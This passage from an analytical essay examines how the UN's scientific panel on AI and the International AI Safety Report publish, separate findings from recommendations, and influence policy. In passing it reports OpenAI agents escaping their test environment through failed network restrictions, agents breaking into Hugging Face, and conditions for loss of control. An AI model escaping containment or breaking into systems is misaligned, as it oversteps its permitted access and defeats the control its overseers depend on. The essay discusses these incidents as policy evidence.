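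The weakness of publishing first and reviewing later is that corrections reach fewer people than the original. Journalists covered the brief on 21 September because the General Assembly gave them an occasion to, and few will return to report that the Panel has reworded a paragraph. A body that works this way should therefore check its press release and summary most strictly, because it can't effectively take them back.

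A less obvious drawback of rapid updates is that they leave little time for scientific consensus to form. When the preliminary report came out, Ressa said that the Panel had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). She also called AI a field that "changes faster than any of us can write about", which makes that requirement hard to meet. Scientists cannot form a consensus about an incident within 26 days of the first detailed reports, because they have had no time to repeat the analysis or publish their objections. The Panel's 40 members can agree among themselves, but only on the basis of the same few documents.

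Even so, it is better to publish quickly and state plainly that an account is provisional than to wait for a full review. A review on the IPCC's minimum timetable takes 22 weeks, long enough for a quantity that doubles every four months to grow to about 2.4 times its original size. Diplomats were discussing the incident in September, and without the brief they would have had to rely on company statements and news reports. The label "unedited" is a poor way to mark an account as provisional, since a reader may think it refers to spelling. "Based on two companies' disclosures and one limited outside investigation" would be much more informative.

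### Levels, trends and conditions

Writers can also keep an assessment current, without adding review time, by choosing statements that stay accurate for longer. A sentence like "Agents reliably complete half-hour tasks" starts to become wrong at once. If the report instead gives the trend, as in "The length of these tasks doubles every four to seven months", readers can update the figure themselves. A report can also describe what would have to be true for something to happen, and that description can stay correct however far the technology advances.

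An assessment's account of the conditions for a risk can stay useful longer than its description of current capabilities. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that systems at the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control, and anyone reading that today has to ask whether it is still true. They also gave three conditions for loss of control. Bengio listed nearly the same ones in September (a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it), and the Panel could apply them to an incident that nobody had known about in February.

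According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026), Bengio was asked at a summit session on 20 February what had changed since the 2025 edition. He pointed to AI agents that run for long periods, have access to credentials and the internet, and interact with one another. Five months later, agents with broadly these features broke into Hugging Face. He had not predicted that event, but a security team that took his description seriously would have known what to look for.

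Trends can also mislead, because an error in the rate grows over time. A doubling time of four months is hard to tell from one of seven after a few weeks, but after 14 months the faster rate gives a horizon of nearly six hours where the slower one gives two. Trends end, too, and progress stalls in one of the OECD's scenarios for 2030. In that scenario, a minister who had extended the curve to that year would be badly wrong.

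A report should still state current capabilities alongside growth rates, since a growth rate is useless without a starting point and a minister may need to know what AI systems can do now. Bengio's team could have written that in late 2025 leading agents reliably completed coding tasks of about half an hour, that this length had more than tripled in a year, and that at recent rates it would reach between two and six hours by early 2027. METR's figure for May would then have been within the projected range, only earlier than expected, instead of seeming to contradict the report.

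Statements about conditions also have limits. They can be so general that no event could prove them wrong, and a government cannot use them to judge how urgent a problem is. An assessment made up only of such statements would never go out of date, but it would be of little use to anyone planning next year's budget.

### When the next editions are due

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is due to deliver its next annual report for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The panel also plans more thematic briefs on "emerging or fast-moving issues", but these have no fixed dates. The Indian Express expects the 2027 report to be more comprehensive than the first.

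The Safety Report's future is less clear. At the session on 20 February, Bengio promised continued support for independent assessments of this kind, but his team does not seem to have announced a date for a third edition or issued a Key Update in 2026. The interim report and both full editions came out shortly before an international AI summit. If that pattern continues, the third edition could appear in early 2027, only a few months before the UN report.

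Both bodies tend to publish when governments meet. The UN Panel released its first report five days before a Global Dialogue, its first brief on the eve of the General Assembly's main debate, and its second brief the day before the Bridgetown summit. This timing helps the writers reach ministers while they are paying attention, but developers do not schedule model releases around diplomatic meetings. The two teams could at least publish at different times of year. A Key Update each September would fall about midway between February editions and a few months after the UN Panel's May report.

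Two or three staff could maintain a web page with a dozen of the figures that go out of date fastest, such as time horizons and test scores. They could update it every month, without waiting for a new edition, and give the date and source of each figure. The writers could then keep their longer texts for judgements that need a group of experts.

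## Informing policy without recommending it

Governments asked both bodies to inform their decisions without telling them what to decide. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". An assessment is policy-relevant if it answers factual questions that decision-makers face, such as whether a safety test works, and prescriptive if it tells them what to do about the answer. Bengio and colleagues write that the Safety Report "does not make specific policy recommendations", a slightly weaker commitment because it leaves room for general ones.

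### Findings, conditionals and recommendations

Experts could write any of these sentences about the OpenAI agents that got out of their test environment in 2026:

- A finding: the network restrictions failed to contain the agents in these tests.
- A conditional: to make such escapes less likely, it helps to run the tests on computers with no internet connection.
- A recommendation: governments should require developers to run such tests on disconnected computers.

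The finding does not show that disconnecting the computers would reduce escapes, because agents might get out some other way. The experts need separate evidence for that. The recommendation also assumes that fewer escapes are worth slower and less realistic testing, and that a law would work better than leaving the matter to developers. Scientists can estimate how much testing would suffer, but governments have to decide whether to accept it.

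Words such as "must", "need" and "requires" appear in both conditionals and recommendations, so they are a poor guide to which one a sentence is. It is more useful to ask what goal is assumed and what drawbacks pursuing it would have. If nobody could object to the goal and the authors mention no drawbacks, most readers will take a conditional as a recommendation.

### The test applied to the two main reports

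The table applies this test to sentences from the summaries of both main reports and from the UN Panel's September brief on the OpenAI incident.

| Text | Wording | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, February 2026 | Reliable safety testing before deployment "has become harder to conduct" | Finding |
| Safety Report, February 2026 | To realise AI's full potential, "risks must be effectively managed" | Conditional that names no particular action |
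| UN Panel, July 2026 | Reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking" | Finding |
| UN Panel, July 2026 | Realising AI's full benefits while minimising its risks "requires good governance" | Conditional that is nearly true by definition |
| UN Panel, July 2026 | Realising AI's opportunities safely "requires dedicated investments and policies" | Conditional that works as a recommendation |
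| UN Panel, September 2026 | The incident shows why layers of safeguards "need to be combined" | Recommendation, unless the reader supplies a goal |

In their summary, Bengio and colleagues mostly keep to findings. They report that 12 companies published or updated frontier AI safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve. They add that most risk management is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions are starting to turn some practices into law. Supporters and opponents of regulation can both accept this statement, which is a good sign that it is a finding. Supporters can read it as a gap that the law should fill, and opponents as proof that companies act without being forced.

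The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI goes further in the governance passage of its July summary. In a sentence that is formally about what safe use of AI requires, it calls for policies "to incentivize equitable access and reward innovation". Hardly anyone opposes safe use, but a government that expects markets to spread AI without incentives would disagree with the means, and the Panel cites no evidence against that view in the summary.

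A single word can have the same effect. The Panel writes that the "institutions needed to provide independent capability and risk assessments remain embryonic". This is mainly a finding about how undeveloped those institutions are, but "needed" implies that somebody should build them. The Panel could have omitted the word without losing information.

Near the end of the summary, the Panel writes that "concrete next steps" exist and that each requires sustained investment in member states' capacity. This is the least helpful sentence in the summary because the steps aren't listed, so a finance minister learns that she should spend money but not what it would buy.

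The Panel does better on jobs, where it links a goal to some means of reaching it. It names four investments (in skills, workflows, infrastructure and labour-market institutions) that could help AI create jobs, and warns of wider inequality without them. But a government choosing between retraining workers and improving infrastructure would also need to know roughly how much each one contributes.

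### Options in the September brief

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says on its page about the September brief that it reviewed approaches from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity "rather than issuing recommendations". It presents these approaches as options for decision-makers.

The members note, for example, that no single organisation or country sees enough AI incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Readers will think of sharing incident reports across borders, but a government that worries about exposing secrets can accept the finding and still decide against sharing, or share only some details.

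Another passage, which Common Dreams quotes, is less careful. The members conclude from the failures at OpenAI that developers need to combine several layers of safeguards, but OpenAI already had several layers, and they failed together. The incident is at least as good an argument for strengthening each layer, or for making sure that the layers do not share a weakness. Experience in fields such as aviation would better support the members' conclusion.

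In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that AI safety may be becoming a question of "collective security", and not only of corporate management. At the UN, "collective security" usually refers to states acting jointly against threats to peace, so the phrase may mean more to diplomats than to engineers. The Panel's reason is that a local failure could spread across borders. This supports some form of international cooperation, but it does not show that security institutions should lead it.

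### From "may be" to "must"

Journalists turned some of the Panel's cautious sentences into demands when they paraphrased them. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* turned the suggestion about collective security into a statement that AI safety "must no longer be treated merely as a corporate governance issue". In July, The National wrote that the Panel's report had urged governments to strengthen international cooperation and invest in technical expertise. The closest passage in the summary is a sentence about next steps that require investment. That sentence is already a recommendation in effect, so the journalist's reading is understandable.

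The Panel also contributes to the confusion through its publicity. UN News, the UN's own news service, ran its story on the brief under the headline "UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance". The closest the press release comes to such a call is a quotation from one member, Qinghua Lu, who said that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". She is entitled to that opinion, and most of her colleagues probably share it, but journalists will reasonably treat a quotation in the Panel's own press release as the Panel's position. The Panel could avoid this by stating at the start of its press releases that it is not making recommendations.

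### What others say when a report comes out

UN Secretary-General António Guterres introduced the preliminary report on 1 July and told governments "do not wait". According to the UN's automatic transcript of the briefing, he left before the co-chairs spoke, "in full respect for the panel's independence". He warned that governments and people will have less say the longer AI advances without shared rules, and made clear that this lesson was his own.

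The press release blurs the distinction between informing policy and recommending it. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Guterres said part of the report's message was that waiting was increasingly harmful, and urged leaders to act "without delay". The Panel wrote that evidence might come too late, but it did not show that any particular rule was ready for adoption. The recommendation to act came from Guterres, and urging governments to act is a normal part of a Secretary-General's job.

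Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the Panel's secretariat, also overstated the report, but in a different way. UN News' *‘The science is here’* quotes him as saying that the effects of AI it describes are "independently verified", but the Panel reviewed existing studies and did not repeat them.

At the July briefing, the co-chairs moved between informing policy and recommending it. Yoshua Bengio said that the world needs to tackle AI's problems at the international level because cyberattacks cross borders. Moments later he stressed that the Panel should stick to its mission and not make recommendations. Maria Ressa told reporters that "the window to act is open", and said in the press release that the risks were "too high". Whether a risk is too high depends on how much risk someone is willing to accept, so the Panel could not find the answer in the research.

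Both co-chairs sometimes make clear when they are speaking in another role. Ressa said that she was not speaking as a Panel chair when she suggested that journalists should take the issue to citizens if governments failed to act. The two also published a separate message under their own names. When the Safety Report came out in February, Bengio told the newsletter Transformer that an international agreement was in countries' rational interest. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) notes that he was speaking as a researcher, not as Chair.

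The Safety Report also has this problem, because it contains forewords by ministers. In his foreword, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, calls fair access to computing power and data "essential". He also says that the edition reviews the concentration of power, though the report has no section on it. Anyone who quoted these remarks as the Safety Report's conclusions would be misattributing a government's views. Bengio's team could publish the forewords separately without reducing the report's scientific value.

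### Why the experts hold back

At the July briefing, Gabriel Elizondo of Al Jazeera asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine AI models before their release. He called the question urgent because the US government had withdrawn two models, Mythos and Fable 5, and restored them only the night before. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa admitted the answer might "sound like a cop-out", but said that holding back makes the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

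They argue that governments with different policies can still accept the same facts. If the Panel recommended licences for frontier models, a government that opposed licences would have a reason to attack the evidence behind them. The members would also be giving advice that they are not especially qualified to give. Most are computer scientists, and knowing how a model fails is not enough to decide how many jobs or how much economic growth to give up for a safer one.

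The argument for leaving out recommendations mainly concerns governments that accept the Panel. The 117 that voted for its members disagree among themselves about AI policy, and many of them would have found something to oppose in a list of recommendations. Restraint does not always win trust, however. The United States voted against the members before they had written anything. It seems to object to the Panel itself, and careful wording is unlikely to change its position.

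A better reply is that restraint disadvantages countries with few experts. A large ministry can work out its own options from a finding, but a small one may have nobody to do so. This seems a good reason to write more conditional statements, with evidence and costs attached, rather than to start recommending policies. Ressa described the Panel's job as giving governments "the evidence and the options", and so far it has supplied much more evidence than options.

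### The values in choosing what to assess

Critics can object that experts are not neutral even when they recommend nothing, because someone has to choose which risks and remedies to assess. In July the UN Panel said it would focus on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, but which ones are pressing depends partly on whose problems one considers. The same is true of the Safety Report team's decision to drop copyright and the environment.

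The choice of which remedies to cover can steer governments even more, since they are less likely to adopt an option they have not read about. The Safety Report's chapter on risk management is about 50 pages long and has sections on risk management practices, technical safeguards, open-weight models and societal resilience, among others, but no separate section on legal liability for harm. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, calls liability "the first line of defence", according to Hindustan Times. He may be wrong, but a government would want to see the evidence for liability next to the evidence for safeguards.

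The experts can answer that values may influence which questions they ask without making the answers subjective. Whether a safeguard fails in a test does not depend on why the test was run. This defence works well for individual findings but less well for a whole report, because true findings about only one kind of remedy would still push readers towards that remedy.

The objection shows that no assessment can be completely neutral. This does not justify recommending policies, which would add a second set of value judgements to the first. The better response is for experts to explain how they chose the subjects, assess options they dislike (including doing nothing) and let governments request assessments of missing options.

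### Use and influence

Governments use an assessment when they cite it, discuss it or invite its authors to speak. An assessment has influence if it leads them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Influence is much harder to show than use. Good evidence would be a policy draft that changed after the assessment came out, a decision that depends on a finding available nowhere else, or an official's account of what changed their mind.

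| Event | Connection with the assessment | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Paris summit, February 2025 | The first full Safety Report came out shortly before | That the writers wanted ministers to use it |
| India AI Impact Summit, February 2026 | A session discussed the Safety Report, and Guterres presented the UN Panel | Use |
| Global Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026 | Governments received the UN Panel's report five days earlier | Use, which the UN had planned in advance |
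| Declaration by 22 countries, September 2026 | It came out on the same day as the UN Panel's first brief | A shared concern |

At the summit in India, Singapore's minister Josephine Teo joined a session about the Safety Report, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). The four other participants in that account were all connected with the report: Bengio chairs it, Alondra Nelson and the moderator, Lee Tiedrich, were Senior Advisers, and Adam Beaumont directs the UK institute that supplies most of the Secretariat. The session therefore provides little evidence of how governments outside the project received the findings. Bengio had told Transformer that he expected no treaties from the summit and hoped for informal coordination, which is useful but leaves few documents.

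On the same day, Guterres told the summit that the UN Panel aimed to "make human control a technical reality", as AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026) reports. That would be a task for engineers. The Panel had not yet met and had no findings to cite, so he was using its existence to argue for regulation based on science.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

Governments are supposed to turn the evidence from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI into policy at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The first Dialogue was scheduled for 6 and 7 July 2026, and Ressa told reporters that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva". The Panel described its preliminary report as "a common scientific starting point" for the discussion.

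The timetable gave the report little chance to influence the Dialogue. Governments received the report on a Wednesday and the Dialogue was due to open the following Monday, so delegations had two full working days to read it, consult their ministries and change their positions. The Panel's page has the full text only in English and French, but it has the executive summary in all six official UN languages. Delegates who work in Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish would mostly have had to rely on the summary, where the Panel's wording is closest to recommendation.

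The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will be a fairer test of the Panel's influence, because its co-chairs are meant to seek "common understandings" among governments. It would be good evidence of influence if an early draft treated testing before release as a sufficient safeguard and the final version added monitoring after release because the Panel had reported that tests are unreliable. A sentence welcoming the Panel's report would show only that delegates knew about it. To have any influence, the Panel would have to publish at least a month or two before the meeting.

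### The declaration of 21 September

On 21 September 2026, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control". According to dpa-AFX, the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister led the initiative, and the text indicates that an independent supervisory body is necessary. Guterres welcomed their leadership. He also noted a call for states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches certain capability levels.

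Such an institution would be close to what Elizondo had asked about in July. Politicians were recommending what the experts had declined to recommend, which is how the division of labour is supposed to work. But this does not show that the experts influenced the politicians.

The Panel published its brief on the day of the declaration. Governments usually negotiate such texts for weeks, so the brief probably came too late to change the wording, unless diplomats had seen a draft. The July report is a more plausible influence, because the Panel had already written there that reliable methods of control were lacking, but the signatories could have learned this from the Safety Report or from coverage of the OpenAI incident. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had also warned earlier that month about losing control of AI. dpa-AFX does not report that the declaration cites the Panel.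 Guterres praised both texts on the same day, which may make them look more closely connected than they were.

### Why recommendations leave clearer traces

The clearest case of influence in this history involves a body that did make recommendations, the UN's earlier advisory body. It called for a panel to provide impartial knowledge about AI, as ThePrint reported, and the General Assembly created one about a year later. Governments had their own reasons for wanting a panel and changed the design, but the result clearly corresponds to the proposal.

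An assessment's influence is rarely this easy to trace. If a minister reads in the Safety Report that safety tests are unreliable and quietly drops a plan that depended on them, no document will cite the report. Counting citations would miss this decision but include every speech in which the speaker mentions an assessment out of politeness.

Where citations appear matters more than how many there are. If a parliament mentioned the UN Panel in the preamble to a law, the reference might have been added for show after the policy was settled. If it adopted the Panel's definition of loss of control as the trigger for a legal duty, the Panel's work would affect what companies have to do. Even then, lawmakers might have chosen the definition because it suited a decision they had already made.

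Both bodies could collect better evidence by asking governments, a year after each report, which decisions it had affected and which finding had mattered. Some officials would exaggerate the report's influence, so the bodies should ask them to name a particular draft, budget or rule that changed. The answers would also help the experts decide what to assess next by showing which findings governments had been unable to use.
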